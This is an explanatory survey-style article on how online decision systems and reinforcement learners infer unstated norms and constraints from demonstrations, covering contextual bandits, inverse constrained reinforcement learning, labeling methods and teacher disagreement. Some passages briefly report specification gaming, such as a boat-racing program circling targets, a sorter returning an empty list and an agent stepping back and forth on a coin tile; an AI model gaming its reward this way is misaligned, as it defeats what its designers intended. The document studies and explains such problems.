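# Learning unstated behavioral norms from demonstrations in online decision systems

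## The problem and the basic tools

An online decision system is a program that repeatedly makes the same kind of choice, observes each result, and adjusts while people are using it. Film recommenders are a familiar example, and other systems propose drug doses or steer vehicles. Such a system learns from a reward, a number it receives after each choice, and comes to prefer choices that bring higher rewards. People usually also want it to respect norms, which are limits on acceptable behavior that they follow themselves and expect of others, often without having written them down. Researchers who work on learning norms from demonstrations study how a system can infer these limits from examples of acceptable behavior and then respect them while it continues to learn from reward.

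Suppose parents open a film-service account for their twelve-year-old daughter and mark a few dozen titles as ones she may or may not watch, without stating a rule or giving further guidance. Every evening the recommender proposes a film, the daughter rates it, and the recommender learns from the rating. Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) built a system for roughly this situation in *Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems*. In their terms, the parents are the teacher and the marked titles are the demonstrations.

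The ratings measure what the daughter enjoys and contain no information about her parents' opinion of horror films. If she loves horror, she gives each horror film five stars, and the recommender, working as designed, proposes more. Balakrishnan and colleagues tested this problem with 100 users and 1,000 films from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. They assigned each user a random age and invented a table of which genres each age group may see. A recommender that learned from ratings alone had no reason to follow the table, and broke it in some 22,000 to 28,000 of 50,000 choices. One that used the table as a filter never broke it but received slightly less reward. On a scale from 0 to 1, it fell short of the best possible reward by 0.21 to 0.23 per choice, compared with 0.17 to 0.18 for the unrestricted recommender. Because the table was invented and the ages were random, the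 violation rate of about half is not an estimate for real families, in which taste and suitability presumably go together to some extent.

This problem differs a little from the better-known trouble with rewards. *Building Ethically Bounded AI* (Rossi and Mattei, 2018) retells several cases of "specification gaming", in which a system earns its reward in a way nobody intended. In one, a program in a boat-racing game circles to hit the same targets repeatedly. In another, a sorting program always returns an empty list, which counts as sorted. In those cases the designers described the task badly. In the film case, the reward may describe the daughter's enjoyment perfectly, but the norm is missing because it belongs to somebody else.

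### Examples instead of rules

If the parents can state a rule, designers should use it. Balakrishnan and colleagues point out that bandit methods for constraints known in advance already existed. But people can often recognize a violation without being able to define it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of merging onto a highway. The acceptable gap between cars shrinks when traffic is slow and dense and the weather is good, and grows with speed and rain. Few of the experienced drivers who keep the right gap could write a formula for it. Even when each limit is easy to state, there may be too many of them. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, make this point about robots, for which a user would have to program every limit on every task the robot performs.

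Written rules also go out of date. The daughter will be thirteen next year, for example, and her parents' norm will change as she gets older. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) lists poor adaptability as a weakness of systems that start from formalized ethical principles, and cites a review in which only one of ten approaches could keep learning.

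However, examples are ambiguous. Unlike a stated rule, which anyone can read and dispute, a set of marked films is compatible with many rules, and an algorithm has to pick one. Much of the field's difficulty comes from this ambiguity.

### One choice at a time: the contextual bandit

The simplest formal model of the recommender is the contextual bandit. At each step $t$ the system sees a context $c(t)$, a list of numbers that describes the situation, picks one of several options (arms), and learns the reward of that arm only. How the daughter would have rated the other films stays unknown. A common version assumes that the expected reward of arm $k$ is linear in the context:

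$$E[r_k(t) \mid c(t)] = \mu_k^\top c(t)$$

where $\mu_k$ is a list of weights that the system has to learn. If the context merely marks whether it is a school night or a weekend, the two weights for "a comedy" are just its expected rewards on those two kinds of evening.

The system must try unfamiliar arms to learn about them, while mostly using the ones known to be good. Thompson sampling is a standard way to do both. For each arm, the system keeps a bell-shaped distribution over the weights, which is wide where there is little data. At each step it draws one set of weights per arm, plays the arm with the highest predicted reward under those weights, observes the reward, and updates that arm's distribution. Suppose comedies have averaged a reward of 0.7 over two hundred evenings and documentaries 0.6 over two. The draws for comedies all predict rewards near 0.7, while those for documentaries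 vary widely, so the system sometimes picks a documentary. After enough trials the draws for documentaries narrow too, and the system usually picks them only if their average reward is higher.

Two running totals measure how well this goes. Regret is the reward lost by comparison with the best available choices, and behavioral error is the number of times the system broke the true constraint:

$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( r^*(t) - r(t) \right), \qquad E(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} e(t)$$

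Here $r^*(t)$ is the reward of the best arm at step $t$, and $e(t)$ is 1 if the choice at step $t$ broke the constraint and 0 otherwise. The system observes $r(t)$ every evening but never $e(t)$, because the parents are no longer there. It must learn anything it knows about their norm beforehand, so Behavior Constrained Thompson Sampling, the algorithm of Balakrishnan and colleagues, learns from the teacher in one phase and recommends in the next.

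### Choices with consequences: MDPs and their inverses

A bandit treats each evening as a fresh start. Often that is wrong: a child who has seen the first film of a series wants the second. A Markov decision process (MDP) allows for this. It consists of states $s$, actions $a$, probabilities of moving from one state to the next under each action, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that says which action to take in each state, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. A constrained MDP adds a cost $c(s,a)$ and a cap $\epsilon$ on its total:

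$$\max_\pi \; E_\pi\!\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E_\pi\!\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le \epsilon$$

Let the cost be 1 for each frightening film and 0 for any other. The constraint is hard if the cap is zero, which rules out frightening films altogether, and soft if the cap is above zero. Liu and colleagues note that a soft cap holds only on average, because it limits the expected cost. A month with six frightening films is therefore permissible if enough other months have none, though parents who say "not too many" may not mean an average.

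Everything so far derives behavior from rewards and constraints. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead starts from demonstrations and looks for a reward function under which the demonstrated behavior would be optimal or nearly optimal. If the parents themselves keep picking short comedies over long dramas, IRL might return a positive weight on comedy and a negative one on length. The answer is never unique. A reward of zero everywhere makes every behavior optimal and so fits any demonstrations (Scobee and Sastry, 2019, *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*), and IRL methods need some further assumption to exclude such answers.

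Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) takes the reward as known and looks for the constraint. In Scobee and Sastry's maximum likelihood form, it seeks the set of forbidden choices $C$ that makes the demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$ most probable:

$$C^* = \arg\max_{C} \; P(\mathcal{D} \mid r, C)$$

Suppose the parents know that their daughter gives shark films five stars, but on forty family evenings they have put on films she gives four. If they cared only about her ratings, they would not do that, so the most likely explanation is that shark films are off limits. The evidence is that the demonstrators passed over an option with a higher reward, even though nobody marked any film as forbidden. This is why ICRL usually requires a known reward. Liu and colleagues observe that if both the reward and the constraint are unknown, many different pairs of them explain the same behavior.

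### Why not put the limit into the reward?

Many norms are better modeled as constraints than as penalties within a single reward function learned by IRL. Scobee and Sastry describe a general model of driving with speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular road may have a speed limit of 100 km/h, and a particular car's engine may limit acceleration to 4 m/s², but the driver still wants to arrive soon. A simple reward plus these two limits describes the driver completely, and on the next road only the speed limit changes. A single reward function would have to encode both the wish to arrive soon and the refusal to exceed 100 km/h in the same quantities.

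A constraint and a penalty can lead to different choices once circumstances change, as a small example from Liu and colleagues shows. The shorter of two routes passes through a certain state and earns 10, while the longer avoids that state and earns 9. The expert always takes the longer route. Forbidding the state would explain this, and so would a penalty of more than 1, say 1.5. Both explanations reproduce the expert's behavior exactly. But if the longer route earns only 8 somewhere else, a system using the penalty takes the shorter route, which is worth 8.5, while a system using the constraint still avoids it. In the family's case, a system using a penalty would recommend a horror film tonight if a few good comedies left the catalogue.

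An enormous penalty would in effect be a hard constraint, and its size would not come from the demonstrations, which show only that the penalty exceeds 1. Chou and colleagues also point out that when a limit is expressed as a penalty, one cannot tell whether a demonstrator made a move to avoid the penalty or because the move served the task anyway, so the learned limit transfers poorly to tasks with other goals.

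In a fixed environment, however, a correctly weighted penalty can produce the same behavior as a soft constraint, and Liu and colleagues report in their survey that learning the combined reward directly makes training more stable. The advantage of a separate constraint is that it can transfer to settings where the rewards differ. This often matters for an online decision system because its reward estimates shift with each new rating, so a penalty that outweighed the reward for violating a norm last month may not outweigh it now.

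### Where the field came from

The idea of teaching machines right and wrong by example is older than these algorithms. In *Artificial Morality*, Allen, Smit and Wallach (2005) sorted the strategies for building ethically acceptable machines into top-down ones, which start from an ethical theory, bottom-up ones, which let acceptable behavior emerge through learning, and hybrids. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) observed that engineers might treat ethics as one more set of constraints on a program, which could be specific ("Obey posted speed limits") or abstract, and hard or soft. They cautioned that such a machine would behave inoffensively only in situations its designers had foreseen.

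Researchers at IBM applied the bottom-up strategy to online systems in 2018. They first showed the film recommender in a conference demonstration, *Using Contextual Bandits with Behavioral Constraints for Constrained Online Movie Recommendation* (2018), then published the algorithm with its analysis and a second experiment on doses of the anticoagulant warfarin. *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) moves from single choices to sequences of choices. At each step, an orchestrator selects either a reward-seeking policy or a norm-following one to act.

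Roboticists studied the problem more to avoid collisions than for ethical reasons. Chou and colleagues built their method on the observation that if a demonstration is both safe and optimal, any more efficient way of doing the same task must break some constraint, since otherwise the demonstrator would have used it. Scobee and Sastry added a way to rank candidate constraints by how well they explain the demonstrations. Both methods needed a model of how actions change the world. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Anwar, Malik and colleagues did without that model, handled high-dimensional problems, and reported that the learned constraints carried over to agents with different bodies or rewards.

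The robotics work still has two branches, as Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, describe it. Constrained inverse optimal control reads the constraint off the mathematical conditions that an optimal demonstration must satisfy. It needs little data but typically requires known equations of motion. ICRL does without the equations, but often has to try actions out during training, some of which may break the very constraint it is looking for. (The word "online" causes confusion here. In ICRL it means that the algorithm may interact with an environment while it trains. It does not mean that the system goes on learning in service, as the film recommender does.)

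### From examples to a working norm

The job has five steps. First, someone collects examples; in the family's case, the parents mark titles. An algorithm then infers a constraint from these examples. Someone checks the constraint before it is used, for instance by asking the parents about films that one plausible constraint would allow and another would block. The recommender then enforces the constraint while it continues to learn from ratings. Finally, someone audits the result from time to time, because the catalogue changes, the daughter grows up, and the check may have missed something.

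The inferred constraint can differ from the true one in three ways. Suppose the parents actually object to anything likely to give a twelve-year-old nightmares.

The learned rule may be too strict. If all the approved films happened to be animated, the system could conclude that only animation is acceptable, and nothing in the examples would contradict this. Liu and colleagues call the extreme version, a ban on everything the demonstrations do not contain, a trivial solution because it fits any set of demonstrations perfectly. The daughter sees no unsuitable films, but she misses hundreds of good ones, and this loss is counted as regret.

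The learned constraint may be too loose. The parents allowed a horror film one evening when an older cousin was visiting, so it is now in the record of family viewing. Scobee and Sastry's method learns a constraint only if every demonstration respects it perfectly; otherwise, it may learn a less restrictive one. A single exception can therefore prevent it from learning the family's ban on horror. The child's ratings will not correct this, since she may well have enjoyed the film.

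The constraint may also attach to the wrong feature. Balakrishnan and colleagues' recommender described each film by genres such as action, comedy, horror and thriller, none of which means "frightening". Such a system can only learn a norm against films that cause nightmares as a norm about genres, so it bans a gentle thriller and allows a harrowing drama. More examples of the same kind would not help much, because the data does not include the distinction the parents are drawing.

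In an experiment, the researchers can count all such errors because they wrote the true constraint themselves. The parents' constraint exists only in their judgment of particular films, so no one can look up $E(T)$ for it, and estimating it requires asking the parents about more films.

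## Collecting examples of acceptable behavior

The parents in the film example marked a few dozen titles. They could instead have chosen the films themselves for a month while the system kept a record, said yes or no to each film the recommender proposed, or handed over three years of the family's viewing history. These options differ in how much work they require from the parents and in what evidence they provide about the norm.

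### Good behavior, yes/no labels and logs

Roboticists mostly work with recordings of deliberately good behavior. Each recording shows an acceptable way to complete a whole task. If the reward is known, the recording also shows which more rewarding options the demonstrator passed over. Making the recordings takes the time of somebody skilled enough to do the task. Liu and colleagues note that this limits the approach to systems that people can operate directly.

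Recordings of this kind contain almost no violations. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024) gives the plain reason: a robot usually runs inside its safe region, so examples of unsafe behavior are hard to collect. The learner knows that the demonstrated choices are acceptable and has no label for anything else. Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, take this description literally. Their program generates trajectories that earn more than the demonstrations, some of whose states are presumably forbidden, and scores each state $s$ by its average distance to the $k$ nearest demonstrated states:

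$$S(s) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{s' \in \mathrm{kNN}(s)} \mathrm{dis}(s, s')$$

States that score above a threshold serve as examples of forbidden states, and a classifier learns to distinguish them from the demonstrated ones. The user sets the threshold based on how large they believe the forbidden region is. At zero, nearly every state the demonstrators did not visit becomes forbidden, and raising the threshold loosens the constraint. Peng and Billard admit that choosing it can be tricky. For a robot arm among cups, the threshold corresponds roughly to how far the demonstrators stayed from the cups, but the distance between two films has no such obvious meaning.

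An action can be missing from the data for reasons unrelated to any norm. Perhaps the parents never put on a western because the catalogue had none, because westerns bore them, or because they didn't have enough evenings in the month to get to one. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) tested whether an algorithm could learn the walls of a maze as constraints from demonstrations by a simulated four-legged robot, which could walk through the walls with a penalty. From demonstrations of a single route, the algorithm learned imaginary walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. When it learned from all ten tasks together, it approximately recovered the real maze. Demonstrators with different goals have reasons to pass through different places, so a shortcut that all of them avoid is better evidence of a limit.

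Yes/no labels can supply the missing rejections. The system proposes a choice or plays out a sequence, and the teacher says whether it is acceptable. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) restricts the answers to "safe" and "unsafe" because people find these easier to give, and asks about only a sample of the system's trajectories. Teachers may still have to give hundreds of labels. In *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), learning began with ten safe and ten unsafe runs, and an expert then labeled 50 more in each round. Three case studies needed 9, 17 and 6 rounds on average, or about 450, 850 and 300 further labels. A "safe" label on a run applies to every step in it, but an "unsafe" label means only that at least one step was wrong. Labeling single films avoids this problem, but a film the recommender never proposes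 still gets no label, and a recommender that follows the daughter's ratings will seldom propose the kinds she dislikes.

Logs are the easiest evidence to collect because they already exist, but the hardest to interpret because nobody made them to teach. The family's viewing history includes the horror film from the cousin's visit, and methods designed for flawless demonstrations handle such exceptions badly. The history also may not show who chose each film. Similarly, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations* that traffic recordings often don't identify the type of vehicle, or do so only coarsely. Logs do sometimes record how other people reacted. *SCENE* (2026) sorts the turns in group chats into compliance with a norm, breach, sanction and repair. If the mother switched a film off after twenty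 minutes, the viewing history records her rejection without anyone having to ask her.

### The question put to the teacher

Suppose the parents agree to label films. A designer could ask them "Does this film contain frightening scenes?" and block every film that gets a yes, or ask "May your daughter watch this film?" The two questions can give different results even if the norm is "no frightening scenes". Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found such a difference between factual and normative questions in *Judging facts, judging norms*.

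The researchers wrote four fictional rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, an apartment building's rules for dogs, and guidelines for forum comments. Each rule listed three features, any of which was enough to break it. The apartment building, for instance, prohibited dogs that were large, poorly groomed or aggressive-looking. For each rule, the researchers selected 2,000 photographs or comments, and 20 paid online workers labeled each one in each condition. In the descriptive condition, workers marked which features were present without seeing the rule, and the researchers used their answers to determine which items broke it. In the normative condition, workers read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer.

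The descriptive condition produced more violations under all four rules, by an average of less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. When objects were compared individually, the two conditions differed significantly for 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals. Among meals whose descriptive labels were disputed, they differed significantly for 63%.

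Some of this difference could arise because a yes to any of three uncertain questions counts as a violation, so mistaken yeses add up. But workers who knew the rule were also less likely to report 11 of the 12 individual features. Telling the descriptive group what the features were for, such as judging whether clothes suited an office or school, did not remove the difference. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge violations because a wrong verdict, unlike a wrong description of a photograph, may harm somebody. The experiment did not test that explanation directly.

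The difference carried over to classifiers trained on the labels. Those trained on descriptive labels wrongly flagged more objects, and Balagopalan and colleagues compare the loss of accuracy to that from corrupting 20 to 40% of the labels or discarding 50 to 95% of the data. The size of these effects may differ elsewhere, because the researchers chose objects in which at least one feature was arguably present, which probably left out many clear cases, and recruited only workers in the United States and Canada through a single platform.

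The result favors asking the parents directly whether they would allow a film, then asking for their reasons. A constraint built from their answers about frightening scenes would probably be too strict and block films they would have let their daughter watch. Their reasons can still reveal that the constraint is based on the wrong feature. However, the normative group had a written rule to apply and the parents have none, so the experiment does not show how people's verdicts compare with their descriptions when the norm is unstated.

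Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment directly, and newer datasets follow both practices. In *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a test of image moderation, reviewers see the image and the policy together, decide whether the image violates the policy, and only then name the category. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026) breaks moderation policies into small rules and records which ones each case triggers. This makes errors easier to locate, but a verdict computed from the parts may be stricter than one a person would give. In *NoRA* (2026), which concerns what to do next in scenes filmed in first person, annotators list five to ten facts without using words such as "rude". The annotators, rather than a mechanical rule, then link those facts to reasons for acting.

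A language model could answer such questions far more cheaply than a parent. But *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) found that models' answers portray the way people enforce norms as more punitive and interventionist than people's own answers do, and that they vary less. Using a model as the teacher might therefore make the learned norm too strict and hide how much real parents disagree.

### Teachers who disagree

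The mother may rule out all horror while the father accepts the milder kind. Designers usually settle such disagreements with a formula, often without discussing it. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) observes that a majority vote captures the average view and weights every annotator equally, and it advises designers to make such choices openly. Equal weighting may suit questions about a community's norms but not questions that require medical training. *Operationalizing Contextual Integrity in Privacy-Conscious Assistants* (2024), which concerns programs that fill in forms for their users, requires unanimity instead. Eight raters judged all 714 combinations of 51 kinds of personal information with 14 forms, and an item counted as necessary for a form only if no rater disagreed. Under such a rule, adding raters can shorten the list of what the program may share but cannot lengthen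 it.

Averaging can produce a norm that nobody follows. If cars on a highway keep at least 20 meters from the vehicle ahead and trucks at least 40, a learned minimum of 30 is too strict for cars and too loose for trucks. Averaging can also fail when everyone follows the same norm. Kim and colleagues learned a separate constraint from each of their ten tasks, but the average of these constraints did not reproduce the maze, presumably because each one included different walls that did not exist.

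Qiao and colleagues instead learn one constraint for each type of demonstrator, without being told who produced which trajectory. Their algorithm estimates which states and actions are typical of each type, assigns each trajectory to the type it fits best, infers a constraint for each group, trains a policy under it, and repeats. It assigns whole trajectories because two demonstrators with different norms may behave identically in most individual steps. The researchers tested it on two types of simulated robot, one moving forward and one backward, with opposite limits on where they could go. They compared it with the method that Malik, Anwar and colleagues presented in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, which learns a single constraint from all the data. The table gives the share of runs that broke the true constraint for each type of robot.

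| Simulated robot | One constraint for both types | One constraint per type |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 100% / 50% | 0% / 0% |
| Ant | 0% / 67% | 0% / 0% |
| Swimmer | 79% / 100% | 55% / 28% |
| Walker | 100% / 100% | 31% / 25% |

The figures are rough because each method had only three training runs and results vary by up to 25 points, but separating the types helped on every robot. Opposite limits are also the hardest case for a merged constraint, and most disagreements between parents would be milder.

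People may also obey the same limits while wanting different things, as when one driver takes the fastest road and another the prettiest, both within the speed limit. This is the case that Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) treat in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, published in May. Their method, MOCI, separates the demonstrators' preferences and assumes that all of them share one constraint, so it would not separate the mother's norm from the father's. It supposes $K$ types of demonstrator, each with a reward function $R_k$ and a share $p_k$ of the data. A trajectory $\xi$ that avoids the forbidden states $C$ has probability

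$$P(\xi \mid C) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \, \frac{e^{R_k(\xi)}}{Z_k(C)}$$

and any other trajectory has probability zero. Here $Z_k(C)$ adds up $e^{R_k}$ over all permitted trajectories. Forbidding a state shrinks this sum and so makes the observed trajectories more probable, especially if routes through that state would have earned a high reward. The algorithm first estimates how likely each trajectory is to come from each type, then adjusts the shares and rewards to fit. Next it forbids, one at a time, the unvisited states that raise the probability of the data most, and stops when the gain falls below a threshold. It repeats the whole cycle until the fit stops improving.

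The tests used small grids with four kinds of terrain. One simulated expert liked grass, another liked rocks, and neither could enter water. Given ten trajectories from each expert, shuffled and unlabeled, MOCI recovered both experts' main preferences and identified water as forbidden. On a 5-by-5 grid, its mean squared error in recovering the constraint was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for an earlier maximum likelihood method and 0.36 for that of Malik, Anwar and colleagues. Separating the experts contributed little to this advantage. When Shah and colleagues allowed only one type of expert, the average error over 50 datasets was 0.0267, compared with 0.0233 for two types, a difference much smaller than the variation between datasets. Most of the advantage must come from something else, possibly from learning the reward, which the maximum likelihood method takes as given.

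MOCI also marked some harmless cells as forbidden because neither expert had visited them. This happened more often with very few demonstrations, and slightly more often when the grid grew but the number of demonstrations stayed at 20. MOCI never forbids a cell that any demonstrator has entered. If it learned from both parents' choices, it would therefore permit the father's mild horror films even if the mother objected to them.

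### Norms that rarely matter

Even teachers who agree may supply few examples that bear on the norm. Suppose it affects the right choice in 1 of 200 situations. Then 1,000 randomly chosen examples contain about

$$1000 \times \frac{1}{200} = 5$$

that say anything about it, and about one such collection in eight contains two or fewer. If the teacher mislabels 1% of the examples by accident, the collection also contains about ten errors, twice as many as the relevant cases. A system that ignored the norm entirely would still agree with the teacher in about 995 of the 1,000 situations, so a high score on random examples is little reassurance. Over 50,000 choices, the number in the film experiment, the norm would matter about 250 times.

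Unlabeled demonstrations may provide even less information. The parents' choice to avoid a frightening film is informative only if that film would otherwise have been the better choice. If this is true in two of the five relevant situations, the inference rests on two examples.

Targeted collection yields considerably more relevant examples per question. If someone can pick out a group of films in which the norm matters in one case out of four, 20 questions yield about five relevant examples. When there are few possible cases, a designer can ask about all of them, as the privacy researchers did with their 714 combinations. The questions can also adapt to what the system has learned. Peng and Billard's program generates new trajectories in each round, mostly near the edge of its current constraint, where a small error changes which states are allowed.

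A sample chosen this way no longer shows how often the norm matters. In the group just described, relevant cases are 50 times as common as in ordinary use, so a classifier trained on it without correction would predict far too many violations. A designer who records how the examples were drawn can correct for this by giving the overrepresented ones less weight. Weighting cannot make up for cases that nobody thought to include. If the parents and the designer think only of horror films, they will not ask about a war documentary, so some of the questions should still be about films drawn at random.

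## Inferring constraints from what demonstrators avoid

If a driver in a hurry takes the longer of two open roads, something probably kept them off the shorter one. Most methods for learning constraints from good behavior depend on this inference. Zhang and colleagues prove that if a demonstrator always takes the best permitted course of action, any alternative that would have earned more in total must contain at least one forbidden step.

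The proof does not show which step is forbidden, and no real demonstrator is ideal, so the driver may have missed a turn. A usable method has to weigh how surprising the detour is. In 2019, Scobee and Sastry published a way to calculate this, which many later methods adapt.

### How a ban makes the demonstrations more likely

The calculation assumes a demonstrator who usually, but not always, prefers what earns more. A trajectory is a whole sequence of states and actions, such as one drive to work. Under this model, a trajectory $\xi$ with total reward $R(\xi)$ has probability

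$$P(\xi) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{\xi'} e^{\beta R(\xi')}$$

The partition function $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one, as in MOCI's formula. The number $\beta$ describes how consistently the demonstrator pursues reward. When $\beta$ is zero, they choose at random, and as it grows, their choices approach those of a perfect optimizer. Scobee and Sastry leave $\beta$ out because they assume that the scale of the reward already reflects it.

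As in MOCI, the sum $Z(C)$ runs only over the trajectories that a constraint $C$ permits. If $C$ permits all $N$ demonstrations, their joint probability is

$$P(\mathcal{D} \mid C) = \frac{1}{Z(C)^N} \prod_{i=1}^{N} e^{R(\xi_i)}$$

and if $C$ forbids even one of them, it is zero. The product on the right is the same for every constraint that permits the demonstrations. The most likely constraint is therefore the one that makes $Z(C)$ smallest without forbidding anything the demonstrators did. In practice, the method bans whatever the model expected to see often and nobody did.

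Suppose a commuter can take three routes with rewards of −1, −2 and −3, and ten recorded trips all follow the second.

| Banned routes | $Z(C)$ | Probability of the second route | Likelihood of the ten trips, relative to no ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.553 | 0.245 | 1 |
| First | 0.185 | 0.731 | about 57,000 |
| First and third | 0.135 | 1 | about 1.3 million |

The learner should infer that the first route is banned. Without a ban, the commuter would have a two-in-three chance of taking that route on each trip under the model, so ten trips in a row on a worse route would be very unlikely.

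The ban on the third route is a mistake, since that route is worse than the one the commuter takes and there is no need to forbid it. Yet banning it makes the data another 23 times more likely, because under the model an imperfect chooser would take it on about one trip in four. Any ban that removes an unused trajectory raises the likelihood at least slightly, so a method that only maximized likelihood would produce the trivial ban on everything outside the demonstrations.

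The strength of this effect depends on how consistent the demonstrators are. If all three rewards were five times as large, the model would predict almost no trips on the third route, and banning it would multiply the likelihood by only 1.07. An analyst who underestimates the demonstrators' consistency will therefore tend to find norms that do not exist.

### Adding bans one at a time

To avoid banning everything, Scobee and Sastry consider only small candidates, each of which forbids one state, one action or one feature of the environment. Their algorithm starts with no bans. Among the candidates that no demonstration touches, it bans the one that the largest share of expected trajectories would touch at least once. It then updates the expected trajectories and repeats. Searching all combinations of bans would take far too long, but the trajectories ruled out by this one-at-a-time search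 always have at least 63% as much total probability as those ruled out by the best set of the same size.

The algorithm stops when another ban would bring the model's predictions only slightly closer to the demonstrations. It measures the gap by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the observed distribution of trajectories, $P_{\mathcal{D}}$, and the predicted one, $P_C$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\mathcal{D}} \,\|\, P_C) = \sum_{\xi} P_{\mathcal{D}}(\xi) \log \frac{P_{\mathcal{D}}(\xi)}{P_C(\xi)}$$

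This quantity depends on the proportions in the data, not the number of demonstrations, so the same threshold can serve for small and large collections. In the commuter's case, the correct ban reduces the divergence by 1.09 and the false one by 0.31. Scobee and Sastry used a threshold of 0.1 in their main tests, which would accept both bans. A threshold of 0.5 would reject the false ban, but someone could be sure of choosing that threshold only if they already knew which ban was correct.

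More trips would help if the commuter chose as the model assumes, because the commuter would eventually take the third route and rule out the ban. If the commuter never takes that route, the reduction is still 0.31 after a thousand trips.

A single trip can also prevent a correct inference. Suppose one of the ten trips used the first route, perhaps because of an emergency. If the commuter were free to use that route, only about one in 2,700 sets of ten trips would include it once or never, so there is still strong evidence that something discourages its use. But a hard ban would give that one trip a probability of zero, so the algorithm has to discard the ban. The only ban left to consider is the false one on the third route, which now reduces the divergence by 0.094 and just misses the threshold, so the method would return no constraint.

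### Grids and people

Scobee and Sastry first tested the algorithm on a 9-by-9 grid, where simulated travelers wanted the shortest path between two corners. With 100 demonstrations, it found a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and forbidden cells. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left because that move leads away from the goal, so travelers would hardly ever have made it anyway. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the predictions fit the data closely, but many of the bans it inferred were false. More demonstrations reduced the share of false bans.

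In the second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on a floor that the researchers had divided into one-foot cells. The researchers estimated the reward with inverse reinforcement learning from recordings of people crossing the same floor without the obstacle. The algorithm then found an obstacle in the middle, but also banned three harmless cells. It left some of the obstacle's cells unmarked because its earlier bans already made visits to them unlikely. A lower threshold would have marked these cells too, but probably also banned more harmless ones.

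This case was favorable because it included recordings made without the obstacle. The equivalent for a speed limit would be recordings from the same road before the limit was introduced. For most unwritten norms, nobody has recorded how the same people behave without the norm.

### Replacing the list of bans with a neural network

Checking every state and action in turn is feasible on a grid but not for a robot whose state consists of dozens of continuous measurements. Anwar and colleagues therefore trained a neural network $\zeta_\theta(s,a)$ that scores each state and action between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (permitted). The score of a trajectory is the product of the scores of its steps. They kept Scobee and Sastry's likelihood and derived how to adjust the network's parameters $\theta$ to increase it:

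$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \bar{g}_{\text{expert}} - \bar{g}_{\text{policy}}, \qquad g(\tau) = \nabla_\theta \log \zeta_\theta(\tau)$$

Here $g(\tau)$ is the direction to move the parameters to raise the score of trajectory $\tau$ fastest. The bars mark averages of $g$, one over the expert's trajectories and one over those of the best policy found under the current constraint. Each update raises the scores of the expert's trajectories and lowers the scores of the policy's, and the two terms cancel where the expert and the policy behave alike.

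Training alternates between the policy and the constraint. At first the policy pursues the reward almost freely and takes the forbidden shortcut. The expert never used the shortcut, so the network lowers the shortcut's score. The policy then learns again under the new constraint and finds the next-best route. If the expert avoided that route too, the network also lowers its score. This continues until the policy behaves like the expert. Another term in the objective discourages unnecessary bans by favoring scores near 1, much as the stopping rule does in the older method.

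Training a new policy after every adjustment would be slow, so the program reuses old trajectories for several adjustments and reweights them to fit the changed scores. It stops reusing them once the old and new policies might differ too much. Removing either measure made the results worse.

One of their experiments resembles the boat race in which a program circled the same targets. A traveler on a rectangular track earned 3 points for each step onto a coin tile, and the designers wanted it to complete laps. A program that learned from the points alone stepped back and forth on one tile and outscored the expert. With the constraint inferred from the expert's laps, it stopped doing this. The method also reached the expert's level with two simulated robots, a "half-cheetah" and a four-legged "ant", in tests that forbade moving more than three units behind the start.

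An imitation method did equally well in those experiments, but it did worse when Anwar and colleagues used the constraints learned with the ant to train two other robots, a simple one that moves in circles and an ant with two disabled legs. Both reached expert level with the constraint from the likelihood method. Robots trained with constraints from the imitation method or an ordinary classifier never entered the forbidden region, so the problem would not have shown up in a violation count alone. But they earned less than robots that ignored the region, apparently because those constraints banned far too much.

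The true constraint in the transfer test was a single straight boundary, and the network's only input was the ant's position on the floor. The method handled only hard constraints, and its formula, like Scobee and Sastry's, is exact only when actions have predictable results.

### Limits that people sometimes break

Researchers use "soft constraint" to mean either a penalty for each violation or a limit on the average number of violations. A penalty can explain the commuter's single trip on the first route. With a penalty of about 2.9 on that route, the model would predict an average of one such trip in ten.

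In *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022) describe each step by its features, including position, action and cell color, and subtract a learned penalty for each feature from the known reward. If the demonstrators encounter a feature less often than the current model predicts, the algorithm raises that feature's penalty, and if they encounter it more often, the algorithm lowers it. A single violation therefore reduces the estimated penalty but doesn't rule out the constraint.

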